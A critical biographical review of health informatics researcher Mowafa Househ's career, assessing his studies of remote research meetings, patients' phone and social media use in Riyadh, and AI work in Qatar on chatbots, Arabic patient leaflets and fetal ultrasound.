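# Mowafa Househ: a career in health informatics in Canada, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

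## Education in Canada and the doctoral study of remote meetings

Mowafa Said Househ is a professor of health informatics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), a member of Qatar Foundation in Doha. He earned three degrees in Canada, worked at King Saud bin Abdulaziz University for Health Sciences (KSAU-HS) in Riyadh from 2009 to 2018, and then moved to Qatar. Health informatics is the study of how health services, public health agencies and patients use information and computing. Much of Househ's work is in consumer health informatics, the branch that deals with the tools and information patients and the public use themselves. He studied patients' use of phones and social media in Riyadh and turned to artificial intelligence in Qatar.

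Two kinds of literature review recur in his publications. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied on a subject, usually without pooling their results. A systematic review and meta-analysis searches for studies under fixed rules, then pools their results statistically to estimate how well something works, which a scoping review does not do.

### Degrees and posts

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
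|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Bachelor of Commerce | University of Alberta |
| 2000 | Master of Engineering | University of Toronto |
| 2006–2009 | Planning and research analyst | Northern Health Authority, Prince George, British Columbia |
| 2008 (deposited 2009) | PhD in Health Information Science | University of Victoria |
| 2009–2018 | Assistant, later associate professor | KSAU-HS, Riyadh |
| 2014 onwards | Adjunct post; adjunct professor from June 2022 | University of Victoria |
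| 2015 | Academic visiting researcher | Nuffield Department of Medicine, University of Oxford |
| After Riyadh (no published start date) | Professor, College of Science and Engineering | HBKU, Doha |

Househ came to health care from business. In *Under the Nakba Tree*, a memoir published by Athabasca University's press, Househ (2022) recalls specialising in management information systems at Alberta and then hearing a professor, Mike Carter, describe a master's programme in health care information systems at Toronto. An engineering department ran the programme, so his degree was in engineering. In 2006, while he was still writing his thesis, the chair of health informatics at the new university in Riyadh telephoned to recruit him. He went to Prince George instead, where he helped develop health information systems for the regional authority.

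Sources differ on the dates of Househ's doctorate and University of Victoria appointment. The title page of the doctoral thesis, *A Case Study in Knowledge Translation*, is dated 2008, but *Mowafa Househ*, a staff profile from Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), gives 2009 for the degree. The University of Victoria's repository dates the thesis 6 April 2009, so the later year is probably when it was deposited. The staff profile also lists Househ as an assistant or associate professor at Victoria from 2014, while the profile Househ wrote for HBKU's research portal lists "Adjunct Professor" from 1 June 2022. The University of Victoria's *Mowafa Househ* page also gives the higher title, Adjunct Professor. The two dates most likely mark two ranks of one continuing appointment.

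Neither HBKU profile lists the date when Househ started in Doha or became a full professor. The Riyadh entry ends in 2018 with him as an associate professor, so he probably moved that year and was promoted later.

### Researchers, officials and distance

The thesis concerns "linkage and exchange", the Canadian Health Services Research Foundation's term for continuing contact between researchers and decision-makers. The two sides are supposed to work together before, during and after a study, so that officials help shape the question as well as receive the findings. The idea rests on what scholars call the two-communities model, in which researchers are rewarded for publishing and may take years over a question, while officials need answers within days and have little patience with jargon. In interviews for the thesis, officials described much the same pressures, and researchers complained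 that officials sometimes knew the findings and decided against them anyway.

Househ chose drug policy because drug costs made contact between researchers and officials urgent. Canadians spent $27 billion on drugs in 2007, about 16.8 per cent of all health spending. He could also point to a success in British Columbia, where researchers and officials had met face to face over a 1995 drug pricing policy that saved $30 million in its first year. The savings are better evidence for the policy than for the meetings. Malcolm Maclure, who had co-written the account of the policy that Househ cites, co-supervised the thesis. The main supervisor was Andre Kushniruk of Victoria's School of Health Information Science, with whom Househ later edited books. Househ found no research on what happened to linkage and exchange when health researchers and officials had to conduct it at a distance.

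To study this he built a framework of inputs, processes and outputs. He borrowed the layout from research on group decision support systems, which are computer systems for running meetings. Four models and two theories from that field had already given him more than 80 candidate variables, so he kept the inputs that the models had in common and added culture. His five inputs are:

- the communication medium
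- the research task
- the characteristics of the group, such as its size and its members' roles and experience
- the policy context
- the culture of the researchers and officials

These inputs act on three processes. Social interaction norms are the rules, stated or unstated, for who talks and how. Facilitation means running the meeting, which Househ separates from presenting research. Information exchange covers the kinds of evidence people bring up and how they share it. The outputs are members' own ratings, from one to five, of information sharing, interactions, facilitation, trust, cohesion and conflict.

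Househ then watched three Canadian groups at work between 2004 and 2006. He picked them because he could get access and they were willing. The education group was mostly pharmacists who practised "academic detailing", bringing doctors reviews of the evidence on drugs. The research group was evaluating whether a programme to educate physicians saved money. In the decision-making group, senior officials of provincial drug plans and their staff dialled in once a month to hear a researcher speak for fifteen minutes and take questions for five.

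| Group | Members studied | Meetings analysed | Later interviews | Survey replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 20 | 1 in person, 4 by telephone, 4 by web | 7 | 4 |
| Research | 14 | 1 in person, 4 by web | 5 | 7 |
| Decision-making | 27 | 6 by live telephone, 1 recorded | 5 | 6 |

The groups' memberships add up to the 61 participants that Househ, Kushniruk and colleagues (2011) reported in *The use of conferencing technologies to support drug policy group knowledge exchange*. For web conferences, the groups used Elluminate Live, a program with a shared whiteboard, text messages, voting buttons and a button for raising a hand. Only one person could speak at a time, which explains much of what followed.

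The study used baseline interviews, observation notes, meeting transcripts, follow-up interviews in mid-2007, and the survey. Househ sorted phrases from the transcripts and follow-up interviews into categories from the framework, and made new categories where those did not fit.

### What happened in the meetings

In both web-conferencing groups, only one microphone could be open at a time, so members typed and clicked when they would otherwise have interrupted, laughed or applauded aloud. Over four meetings each, the education group sent 160 text messages and the research group sent 77. Speakers ended their turns with the word "over", as on a two-way radio, 261 times in the education group and 47 times in the research group. Househ explains this with adaptive structuration theory, which holds that a technology comes with rules and that groups adapt to those rules and change them through use.

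Members disagreed about the result. One member of the research group said the discipline had cut a two-hour meeting to one hour. Another disliked the hierarchy because somebody had to decide who could speak. Househ's plausible explanation is that the education group rotated the chair among its members, while the research group had one designated facilitator.

In-person meetings scored highest in the survey. The education group, with four replies, gave average scores of 4.5 for in-person meetings, 3.9 for web conferences and 3.6 for telephone meetings. The research group, with seven replies, gave averages of 4.4 for in-person meetings and 3.6 for web conferences. In the research group, the two formats tied on information sharing, cohesion and conflict, and most of the gap came from interactions and facilitation, where in-person meetings scored 5 and web conferences scored 3.

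Househ also concludes that more technological features demand more effort from the facilitator, though the counts are mixed evidence for this. Facilitators in the education group encouraged people to take part 78 times over four web meetings and 11 times in one in-person meeting, or about 20 times per meeting against 11. In the research group, the figures per meeting were about 8 by web and 7 in person, and the facilitator steered the discussion less often by web (about 5 times a meeting) than in person (14 times). Tasks with no in-person equivalent are better evidence. Across the eight web meetings, facilitators proposed using some feature of the software 45 times and dealt with communication problems 18 times. Househ therefore advises having one person run the meeting and another look after the technology, and he added technical facilitation to the framework.

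Househ holds that a group's task has the strongest effect on how much evidence enters the conversation, and that the medium has little effect. The contrast between groups fits the claim about task. In the web meetings of the education and research groups, about 84 per cent of the coded contributions were talk about the job in hand, and nobody cited data from their own research. The decision-making group's briefings contained no such talk but ten references to the speaker's own data. Even there, personal opinion (15 instances) and personal experience (14) were more common than own data (10) or outside literature (6), which fits poorly with Househ's description of those discussions as evidence-based.

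Househ's claim that the medium made little difference depends mainly on what interviewees told him, and the transcripts give some evidence against it. Only the education group used all three ways of meeting. Its members referred to outside literature five times in a single in-person meeting, five times in four telephone meetings, and once in four web meetings. One in-person meeting is too little for a firm comparison, and the agendas differed, but I don't think these counts support his claim.

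The firmest result is probably how each group chose to meet. The education group, spread over five provinces and short of travel money, had moved entirely to web conferencing by January 2005. Most of the research group worked near one another and had a travel budget, and they gave up web conferencing for meetings in person. The officials stayed with the telephone because they were there to listen. One of them treated the briefings as an alert to work in progress, and Househ compares them to a news service that did not change policy. He concludes that web conferencing suits groups with little money, long distances and real joint work to do. The advice is sensible, but he studied only one group in each set of circumstances, so he could not separate the effects of budget, distance and task.

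### The researcher's part in the study

Househ states several limits of his study. He could not compare all three groups across the whole framework because they differed in size, technology and the data he could obtain. His findings apply only to similar cases. He coded the transcripts alone using his own framework, which may have led him to find evidence that supported it, although his supervisor and one participant reviewed the coding. (In a worked example he labels "over" an unstated norm, but his totals count it as a stated one.) Later versions of Elluminate let several people speak at once, which removes the restriction that led to much of the adaptation he recorded.

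His own role is the harder problem, because he describes himself as a non-participant observer, detached from the discussions, but was also the education group's technical facilitator. He taught members to use the web-conferencing software and fixed their microphones. The finding that web meetings need a technical facilitator is therefore partly about his own work, and some of the interviewees who praised web conferencing had learned it with his help.

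Househ had considered action research, in which the researcher works with a group to improve its situation, but rejected it because he wanted to understand the process, not improve it. Yet in his script for the baseline interviews, he told researchers that the project's purpose was "to enhance the collaboration of your group" through web conferencing.

The papers he drew from the thesis, co-authored with all four members of his supervisory committee, differ on this point. *A Case Study Examining the Impacts of Conferencing Technologies in Distributed Healthcare* (Househ, Kushniruk and colleagues, 2009) kept the label of case study and concentrated on how each group arrived at its way of meeting. Its author note, from October of that year, still lists Househ at Northern Health and also as an adjunct professor at KSAU-HS. In 2011 Househ and colleagues condensed the thesis's twelve findings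 into six lessons and dated the study to 2004–2007, which includes the follow-up interviews. They also renamed the method, more accurately, an "action case", a design that mixes observation with some intervention.

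## Research in Riyadh on patients, phones and social media, 2009–2018

When Househ moved to Riyadh, health informatics research had barely begun in Saudi Arabia. Binkheder, Aldekhyyel and Almulhem (2021), in *Health informatics publication trends in Saudi Arabia*, counted 242 publications from 1995 to 2019, only 12 of them from before 2010. A government task force set out in 2002 to build a national electronic health record, and in 2010 the Ministry of Health started a ten-year "e-Health" programme.

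Researchers at KSAU-HS contributed to 105 of the 242 publications, more than those at any other institution. Most of the Saudi work was on clinical systems, such as electronic records and software for ordering drugs and tests. Consumer health informatics, Househ's main interest, was the subject of 54 publications, and "social media" first appeared among the keywords in 2015. Output peaked at 45 publications in 2016 and stayed lower through 2019.

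The count is rough. Binkheder and colleagues left out records that had no abstract or that they could not open, so the true total is higher. They also included any paper whose first author worked in Saudi Arabia, wherever the research took place, so the Saudi total includes Househ's 2011 paper on Canadian drug policy groups. Househ wrote or co-wrote at least 20 of the papers in the reference list of *Health informatics publication trends in Saudi Arabia*. They include studies of electronic records, doctors' computerised orders and a social media campaign to promote breastfeeding.

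Househ was also research director of his college at KSAU-HS for a time. He probably gave up the post before his promotion to associate professor, because an undated biography from the Information Resources Management Association describes him as an assistant professor and "former Research Director".

### The case for social media

The same biography describes his interest as using technology to "empower patients and clinicians", and describes even his doctoral study of remote meetings that way. For patients, empowerment meant having the information and contacts to take a larger part in their own care.

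In 2014 Househ published a literature review, *Empowering patients through social media*, with Elizabeth Borycki and his former supervisor, Andre Kushniruk. They had searched the medical database MEDLINE in September 2012 for "social media" and "patient", and found only 12 relevant papers among 765 abstracts. They concluded that patients were using social media more and that the technology held promise for engaging patients and building communities among them, but they found little evidence that it worked. The problems they listed were privacy and security, poor usability, false identities and misinformation.

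Twelve papers are little evidence for a forecast. A search of one database with two terms could also have missed studies that named Facebook or Twitter without using the phrase "social media". But the review included a frank account of the missing evidence, and Househ tried to supply some of it in several of his later Riyadh papers.

### Reading on phones and using apps

Al Ghamdi, Yunus and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment to test whether people can take in medical information from a health app on a small screen. Househ was corresponding author of the paper, *The Effect of Screen Size on Mobile Phone User Comprehension*. The participants were 45 women studying English translation who had all finished a course in medical terminology. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to each of three Samsung devices. (They call all three mobile phones, but the largest, a "Note 10", was probably the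 Galaxy Note 10.1, a ten-inch tablet.) Each woman found and read five passages in an English-language diabetes app, rated the app, and answered ten multiple-choice questions, five on comprehension and five on recall of details.

| Measure | Small screen | Medium screen | Large screen | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.83 | 20.73 | 18.43 | 0.04 |
| Ease of reading characters | 15.07 | 28.13 | 25.80 | 0.002 |
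| Comprehension | 25.00 | 22.37 | 21.63 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 20.61 | 21.47 | 26.93 | 0.34 |
| Errors | 24.07 | 21.60 | 23.33 | 0.87 |

The figures are mean ranks. The researchers ranked all 45 women on each measure and averaged the ranks within each group, so a higher figure means a longer time, a better score or more errors. The p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if screen size made no difference. Women with the smallest screen read more slowly and found the characters harder to make out, but their comprehension was not measurably worse. An earlier conference version, *Revisiting the impact of mobile phone screen size*, had the same pattern.

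In the abstract of the 2015 paper, Al Ghamdi and colleagues write that screen size affects people's ability to recall information and that bigger screens led to fewer errors. Their results don't support these claims, because neither difference was close to significant and the medium screen had the fewest errors. With only 15 women in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences, so it doesn't establish that people understand equally well on any screen. The researchers acknowledge that they had no access to male participants and that the women, whose mother tongue was Arabic, were reading in English.

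Househ and three co-authors also studied whether patients with depression or anxiety wanted such apps. In *The prevalence and usage of mobile health applications among mental health patients*, Atallah, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) analysed an online survey of 376 people in Saudi Arabia who had one or both conditions. About 46 per cent had one or two health apps on their phones. About 64 per cent used their phones to look up information about their own health, and the same share wanted to use them to track their illness.

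The recruitment method probably inflates the figures. Atallah and colleagues advertised the survey through Twitter accounts about depression and anxiety, online support groups and Facebook pages, so everyone who answered was already looking at mental health material online. Respondents self-reported their depression or anxiety. They were also young (43 per cent were between 18 and 30) and mostly women. The researchers acknowledge the risk of selection bias, but still conclude that a significant number of mental health patients already use or intend to use phones and apps, including apps for mental health.

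Surveys that asked specifically about mental health apps found much lower use. In *Cultivating digital wellness*, a survey of 1,613 Saudis, 69 per cent had heard of at least one mental health app and 20 per cent actively used one. *Smartphone application use patterns for mental health disorders*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that 23 per cent of patients used an app for their current disorder, although 79 per cent were interested in doing so in future. The interest that Atallah and colleagues found is therefore quite believable, but it predicts poorly how many people will go on to use an app.

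### Online information and diabetes care

A survey of people with type 2 diabetes came closer than either of these studies to showing whether going online changed what patients did about their health. *Association of Online Health Information–Seeking Behavior and Self-Care Activities* (Jamal, Khan and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 344 patients at two King Saud University teaching hospitals in Riyadh in February and March 2013. Househ was the ninth of ten authors. The patients' average age was 53.5. Only 134 used the internet, and 96 had looked for health information there. Doctors were the most common source of health information (63 per cent of patients), followed by television (45 per cent).

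Of the 96 patients who searched online, 89 said their health behaviour had changed for the better. Across all the self-care questions, their odds of an active response were 1.56 times those of the other 248 patients, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 3.28. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or somewhat worse self-care.

Jamal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that online searchers were more conscious of their self-care. They cited the higher shares of searchers who would act on severely high blood sugar (68 per cent against 44) and who used exercise and diet to manage the disease (34 per cent against 17). The largest gap was in testing one's own blood sugar, which 93 per cent of online searchers and 29 per cent of the others reportedly did.

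That last figure is probably wrong. The table lists 89 self-testers among the online searchers and 71 among the other patients, a total of 160, but gives only 77 for the whole sample. If the "yes" and "no" counts for the online searchers were swapped, the total would be 78, and the remaining mismatch would be similar to those in other rows. In that case, only 7 per cent of online searchers tested their own blood sugar, and the paper's strongest finding is in the wrong direction. Fewer of the online searchers injected insulin (38 per cent against 50), so they may well have had less reason to test. The table has at least one other error, an odds ratio of 0.14 for acting on severely high blood sugar, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.32.

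Even if the figures are correct, they don't show whether searching online caused the good habits. The online searchers were younger and better educated than the rest, and the researchers interviewed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether the habits came before or after the searching. Three-quarters of the patients were men. The researchers wrote that this was because most of the interviewers were men too, and Saudi women often refuse to be interviewed by men.

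### Support groups for smokers

The most direct claim that social media changed behaviour came from a study of smokers trying to quit, published in 2018. In *The impact of social media-based support groups on smoking relapse prevention*, Al Onezi, Khalifa and colleagues studied 473 smokers in programmes run by a Riyadh hospital complex and an anti-smoking association. Of the smokers, 150 subscribed to support groups on Twitter, 150 to groups on WhatsApp, and 173 to none. Quit rates differed significantly across the three categories and were higher among those with online support. The researchers recommend that smokers who struggle to quit join such a group.

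The evidence doesn't support advice that firm, because the smokers chose whether to join. People who sign up for a support group may already be more determined to quit, and those who are doing well may be more willing to stay. The study was also cross-sectional. Measuring people only once is an awkward way to study relapse, which happens after someone has stopped smoking.

Random assignment deals with self-selection, and it was feasible. *Using WhatsApp and Facebook Online Social Groups for Smoking Relapse Prevention* (Cheung, 2015) reported a randomised pilot trial in Hong Kong three years before the Riyadh paper. In a larger trial, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) put 469 people into WhatsApp discussion groups led by a counsellor for eight weeks and sent 459 others similar advice by text message. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the group from the effect of the advice.

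### Privacy and the doctor's role

Househ's warnings about social media became more specific in 2015, when he co-wrote *Ethical Issues of Social Media Usage in Healthcare* with Denecke, Bamidis and six others, a paper from a working group of the International Medical Informatics Association. They reviewed the literature and discussed it among themselves to produce guidance for clinicians.

Consent was one difficulty. Researchers could easily recruit teenagers through Facebook, but the site had no way to confirm users' ages, and anyone under 18 would need a parent's agreement. The paper suggests approaching the parents instead. Older people with mild cognitive problems might tick a consent box without understanding what it was for, even though this may satisfy the law. For them, the paper proposes tutorials on consent and, in some cases, involving carers and health professionals.

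Denecke and colleagues also worry about what doctors and patients can find out about each other. A patient can look up a doctor's private life, and a doctor can read a patient's blog or check online whether someone who claims to have stopped smoking really has. They warn that such checking may damage the trust on which treatment depends. They consider it ethically questionable for doctors and patients to become "friends" on a social network. They advise doctors to keep private and professional accounts separate, and say that email and similar tools should supplement meetings in person, not replace them.

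The hardest case is the patient who chooses to give up privacy. The paper recounts a 2012 *TIME* magazine story about a man whose wife began having seizures after the birth of their third child. After several doctors had failed to treat her, he posted her medical records and symptoms on Facebook and asked for help. This is the kind of empowerment Househ had discussed about a year earlier, but it depends on making public the information that medical confidentiality exists to protect. Privacy settings don't remove the conflict, because strangers can't suggest a diagnosis without seeing the symptoms. The working group returned to the subject in 2020, after Househ had moved to Qatar. *Ethical Considerations for Participatory Health through Social Media*, by Rivera-Romero, Konstantinidis and colleagues, considered it from the perspective of health workers and policy makers.

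### The registry of implanted devices

Househ also worked on a national registry of implantable medical devices, which the Saudi Food and Drug Authority wanted. Such a registry lets a regulator monitor how devices perform after they go on sale. Baig, Househ and colleagues wrote in *Designing and Developing a Multi-Center/Multi-Device National Registry for Implantable Medical Devices* that the Saudi registry was to combine details of each device with clinical data, so that researchers could study outcomes across the population. Saudi Arabia already had registries for particular diseases, but Al-Surimi, Househ and colleagues, in *Establishing a national medical device registry in Saudi Arabia*, described device registries and the monitoring of devices already on the market as still at an early stage.

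Before connecting hospitals to the registry, the project team had to find out whether they could supply the data. Alshagathrh, Khan and colleagues, in *Building a cloud-based data sharing model for the Saudi national registry*, reported in 2018 on a two-year assessment with 60 health professionals at five hospitals. Househ was again the corresponding author. The assessment covered four things:

- the capacity of the hospital's systems
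- its workflow and operations
- how far clinical staff were engaged
- its technology

The hospitals differed widely in their policies and procedures for implants and in their ability to share data. The team therefore recommended that staff type the information into a central, cloud-based registry by hand, since this relies least on a hospital's own computer systems.

That was a sensible way to start, but staff have to enter data that may already be in the hospital's records, and each extra entry can introduce errors or omissions. Five hospitals are too few to represent the country, but they do show that one automatic connection would not have suited them all. Alshagathrh and colleagues add that the registry would need national policies and enforced regulations as well as technology. Househ also worked on the policy side, as first author on *Developing a policy and procedure framework and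 manual* (2018), which covers how to run and govern the registry.

### Awards, 2010–2017

The awards that Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists for his Riyadh years are for research, teaching and enterprise.

| Year | Award | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Young researcher award | King Abdullah International Medical Research Center, Riyadh |
| 2014 | Teaching award | His college at KSAU-HS |
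| 2014 | Top 10 projects, Arab Enterprise Forum startup competition | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); held in Cairo |
| 2014 | Second place, National Saudi Healthcare Innovation Award | Saudi Ministry of Health |
| 2014 | Social Media Working Group award | International Medical Informatics Association |
| 2015 | MBC Hope social entrepreneurship award | Middle East Broadcasting Corporation (MBC), with the United Nations volunteer programme |
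| 2015 or 2016 | Researcher award | King Abdullah International Medical Research Center |
| 2017 | Distinguished Arab Scholar award | Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development, Kuwait |

The date is uncertain because the university's page gives 2015 in the biography and 2016 in the list of awards. The page also describes Househ as a "social entrepreneur" but does not name the venture behind the MIT and MBC awards. No good source describing that venture has turned up, so it is unclear what it did or whether the two awards were for the same project.

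## Artificial intelligence research in Qatar since 2018

Much of Househ's research in Riyadh was on people, such as patients with diabetes, smokers and women reading from a phone. In Doha he joined HBKU's College of Science and Engineering, and his research moved towards what software can do with text and images.

Househ's stated aim changed less than his research subject. In an undated speaker biography from Hamad Medical Corporation, Qatar's main public hospital group, his aim is still to empower patients and clinicians, as it was in Riyadh, but the means are AI and mobile technology, and mental health self-care is a particular concern. In his HBKU profile, Househ also emphasises AI that supports patients' health.

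Househ shared the early work with Alaa Abd-alrazaq and Zubair Shah, who were both at the college in 2020. Abd-alrazaq was first author of the two 2020 studies described below, one on chatbots and one on Twitter. Shah, last author of the Twitter study, had already published several papers on health messages on Twitter, and he and Househ wrote about ChatGPT together in 2023. No reliable record of the two men's later posts was found, nor a count of how often each has published with Househ.

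### Chatbots for mental health

One reason for using mental health chatbots is a shortage of staff. In *Effectiveness and Safety of Using Chatbots to Improve Mental Health*, Abd-Alrazaq, Rababeh and colleagues (2020) cite 0.1 psychiatrists per million people in poorer countries and 90 per million in rich ones. Their systematic review and meta-analysis was the first to pool studies of whether chatbots improve mental health.

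Househ and his colleagues searched seven databases and Google Scholar in June 2019 and retrieved 1,048 records. After removing duplicates, they screened the remaining 635, checked reference lists and included 12 studies. Two reviewers selected the studies independently, and Househ acted as third reviewer when they disagreed. Six studies were randomised trials, and the other six had weaker designs, such as testing the same people before and after using the chatbot. The median study had about 72 participants. In eight studies the chatbot followed fixed rules or a decision tree, and in four it used machine learning to interpret what users wrote. The newest study dated from 2018, so none tested anything like ChatGPT, and the review is now mainly of historical interest.

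Four trials had usable figures on depression. They used different questionnaires, so the researchers converted each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The pooled figure was −0.55 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.87 to −0.23). The minus sign means that people who used a chatbot were, on average, less depressed afterwards than people who received usual care or written information.

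The evidence for other outcomes was more limited. Two pooled trials on anxiety showed a difference of 1.38 points in favour of chatbots, but the confidence interval ran from 5.5 points better to 2.74 points worse. Single trials or weaker studies favoured chatbots for stress, distress and fear of heights, and three studies found no significant effect on wellbeing. Only two trials looked for harms, and neither found any. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues rated all six trials at high risk of bias, mostly because the people assessing outcomes knew which participants had used the chatbot.

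They also concluded that the effect on depression was too small for a patient to notice, but they did so by comparing figures in different units. They set the smallest worthwhile change at half a standard deviation, which was 4.7 points on a questionnaire, and compared the effect of 0.55 with 4.7. The 0.55 was already in standard deviations, so the correct threshold was 0.5. The effect is just above that threshold, although its confidence interval extends below it.

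Later evidence suggests that they were right for the wrong reason. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a September 2026 survey of earlier reviews, includes a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants. The effect on depression was 0.29 standard deviations (interval 0.20 to 0.38), well short of half a standard deviation. Small early trials often give inflated results, and that may have happened here. The 32 trials are also dated, because the search for them ended in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

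In 2020 Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues advised people not to use chatbots instead of a mental health professional. They also urged developers to focus on AI chatbots rather than scripted ones, although none of their controlled trials had compared the two. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis from November 2025, gives some support to the focus on AI chatbots. It found small-to-moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress among adolescents and young adults. The effects were larger in trials of generative chatbots, which compose their replies, or retrieval-based ones, which choose them from stored answers.

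This finding is encouraging for generative chatbots but doesn't isolate their effect, because it groups them with another technology and compares results across different trials. Effects were also larger when the control group received only information and when participants already had symptoms, and either could explain part of the gap. The 2020 review had recommended that developers build more chatbots for developing countries. Five years later, none of the trials in the young people's meta-analysis focused on a low-resource setting.

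### Twitter in the first weeks of COVID-19

Househ's earlier writing on social media dealt with how patients and doctors should use it. *Top Concerns of Tweeters During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Abd-Alrazaq, Alhuwail and colleagues, 2020) used Twitter posts as raw data. It analysed tweets collected from 2 February to 15 March 2020 and was published five weeks after collection ended.

Twitter's search tool returned about 2.79 million tweets for "corona", "2019-nCov" and "COVID-19". The researchers removed 1.64 million that were not in English, then 735,182 retweets, then 248,570 in which the search term appeared only in the user's name or profile. That left 167,073 tweets from 160,829 users.

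They sorted the tweets in two stages. First they ran latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. The user sets the number of topics in advance, and they chose 30, following Shah's earlier work on vaccines. They then read the word groups, agreed on 12 topics, and listed keywords for each. A short program assigned each tweet to every topic whose keywords it contained. Another program scored the sentiment of each tweet from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

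| Topic | Tweets | Share of all tweets | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27,128 | 16.2% | 0.028 |
| Deaths | 17,606 | 10.5% | −0.057 |
| Eating meat | 12,772 | 7.6% | 0.082 |
| Fear and stress | 8,785 | 5.3% | 0.015 |
| The outbreak | 7,468 | 4.5% | 0.037 |
| Travel bans and warnings | 4,358 | 2.6% | 0.032 |
| Wearing masks | 3,397 | 2.0% | 0.035 |
| Economic losses | 2,565 | 1.5% | 0.035 |
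| Panic buying | 2,161 | 1.3% | 0.031 |
| Increased racism | 2,136 | 1.3% | −0.033 |
| Bioweapons | 2,021 | 1.2% | 0.016 |
| Quarantine | 2,014 | 1.2% | 0.012 |

The counts add up to 92,411, with some tweets counted more than once because they matched several topics. At least 45 per cent of the tweets therefore matched none of the 12 topics, so the table is an incomplete guide to what users were worried about.

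The sentiment scores are worse. Every average is close to zero, and tweets about fear and stress came out slightly positive. Tweets about eating meat had the most positive score, although most of them blamed meat-eaters for the outbreak. The program probably scored individual words without capturing what people meant by them.

The tweets about meat are still the most useful finding for a health agency. They outnumbered the tweets about masks and quarantine combined by more than two to one, and they were also retweeted the most, about seven times each. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues recommend that governments monitor social media to detect outbreaks and counter fake news. Their study shows that such monitoring can be quick, but they did not test whether it could detect an outbreak. They left the spread of false information to future research.

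The researchers, in Qatar and Kuwait, acknowledge that studying only English tweets limits what they can conclude about a worldwide outbreak. This choice also excluded Arabic tweets. Househ has continued this kind of research. His profile lists a January 2026 paper on loneliness that uses infodemiology, the study of health through the information people post and look for online.

### Patient leaflets in Arabic

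Arabic is central to a more recent project, a system that writes leaflets for patients. It grew out of Alhasan AlSammarraie's doctoral thesis at HBKU. Before building the system, he and Househ reviewed earlier work with large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and write. In this scoping review, *The Use of Large Language Models in Generating Patient Education Materials* (2025), they found that most researchers had tested ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. Few had looked at languages other than English, or at retrieval, in which the model consults a set of documents before it answers.

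AlSammarraie, in *Development and Evaluation of an Agentic LLM-based Rag-enabled Framework*, his 2025 thesis, set out to fill both gaps with a system he calls the Amal Framework, from the Arabic word for hope. It works in three steps:

1. The system searches a collection of Arabic medical texts from reputable sources for material on the patient's subject.
2. A language model writes the leaflet with that material in front of it, so that it depends less on what it absorbed in training.
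3. A second model, the "validation agent", reads the leaflet and blocks it if the advice is harmful or unsuitable.

In *Development and evaluation of an agentic LLM based RAG framework*, Alsammarraie, Al-Saifi and colleagues (2025) tested the writing and the checking separately. To test the writing, they ran each of 12 freely available models in four ways: alone, with more carefully worded instructions, with retrieval, and with both. Another language model scored the leaflets for accuracy, readability, comprehensiveness, appropriateness and safety, and human experts then reviewed them.

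Retrieval gave the best results for 10 of the 12 models. Arabic-focused models took the top nine places, and the best was AceGPT-v2-32B with both retrieval and careful instructions. The experts and the automated scoring ranked the systems in the same order, so a developer could reasonably use automated scoring, the cheaper method, to compare models.

Checking whether leaflets were safe was harder for the models than writing them. The researchers gave each model a mixture of safe and harmful leaflets and counted how often it judged them correctly. Only models with at least 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Fanar-7B, a much smaller model, was poor at checking leaflets even though it wrote well.

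An accuracy just above 80 per cent would mean nearly one wrong decision in five, which is too many for an unsupervised safety check. A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish between types of mistake, and passing a harmful leaflet is much worse than blocking a safe one. A clinician would still have to read each leaflet. The evaluation relied on expert opinion and did not test whether patients understood the leaflets. Househ had tested readers' understanding in his Riyadh experiment with phone screens.

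### Fetal ultrasound

Househ's largest current project, AMAL-For-Qatar, aims to automate the reading of ultrasound videos from early pregnancy. It runs from January 2025 to January 2028. Marco Agus, a computer scientist at HBKU, leads the project, and Househ is one of five other principal investigators.

Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *AMAL-For-Qatar* project description sets out the task. At the scan at 12 to 13 weeks, the software is to take three measurements:

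- nuchal translucency, the thickness of a layer of fluid at the back of the neck
- the length of the nasal bone
- crown-rump length, from the top of the head to the bottom of the spine

Doctors use these to estimate the risk of chromosomal conditions such as Down syndrome. The software is also meant to detect anencephaly, in which much of the brain and skull fails to form, and spina bifida, in which the spine does not close properly. Other groups have automated some of these tasks individually. The team wants a single system that does them all during the scan, because Qatar and the wider region have few specialists in fetal medicine.

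The main results so far are on narrower problems. *AMAL-For-Qatar*, an overview published in June by Alzubaidi, Abbes and colleagues (2026), reports a public dataset of 3,832 annotated images for measuring the fetal head, which it describes as the largest of its kind. It also reports a Dice score of 0.901 for FetSAM, a model that outlines structures in an image. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline enclosed 1,000 pixels, a score of 0.901 would mean that they shared 901.

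That is close agreement, but the project is still some way from its goal. Nuchal translucency is normally less than about three millimetres thick, so an error that hardly matters when outlining something as large as a fetal head could change the estimate of risk. The head dataset consists of still images, while the planned system has to follow video. Alzubaidi and colleagues say they are still working on joining the parts into one system and on the safety problems of using it in clinics.

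Another part, FADA, turns images into written descriptions. In *Fada*, Uzair Shah (not Zubair Shah), Alzubaidi and colleagues adapted an existing model that links pictures to text, using 38,723 ultrasound images. They trained a small number of added parameters and left most of the original model unchanged, which reduced the computation needed. By August 2026, Tariq, Al-Zubaidi and colleagues were presenting FADA as a platform for analysis, decision support and automatic reports (*FADA*, 2026). AI4D's *FADA* page describes what looks like a related open-source project, trained on 20,000 images and intended for clinics in the Middle East and North Africa with older equipment and too few sonographers.

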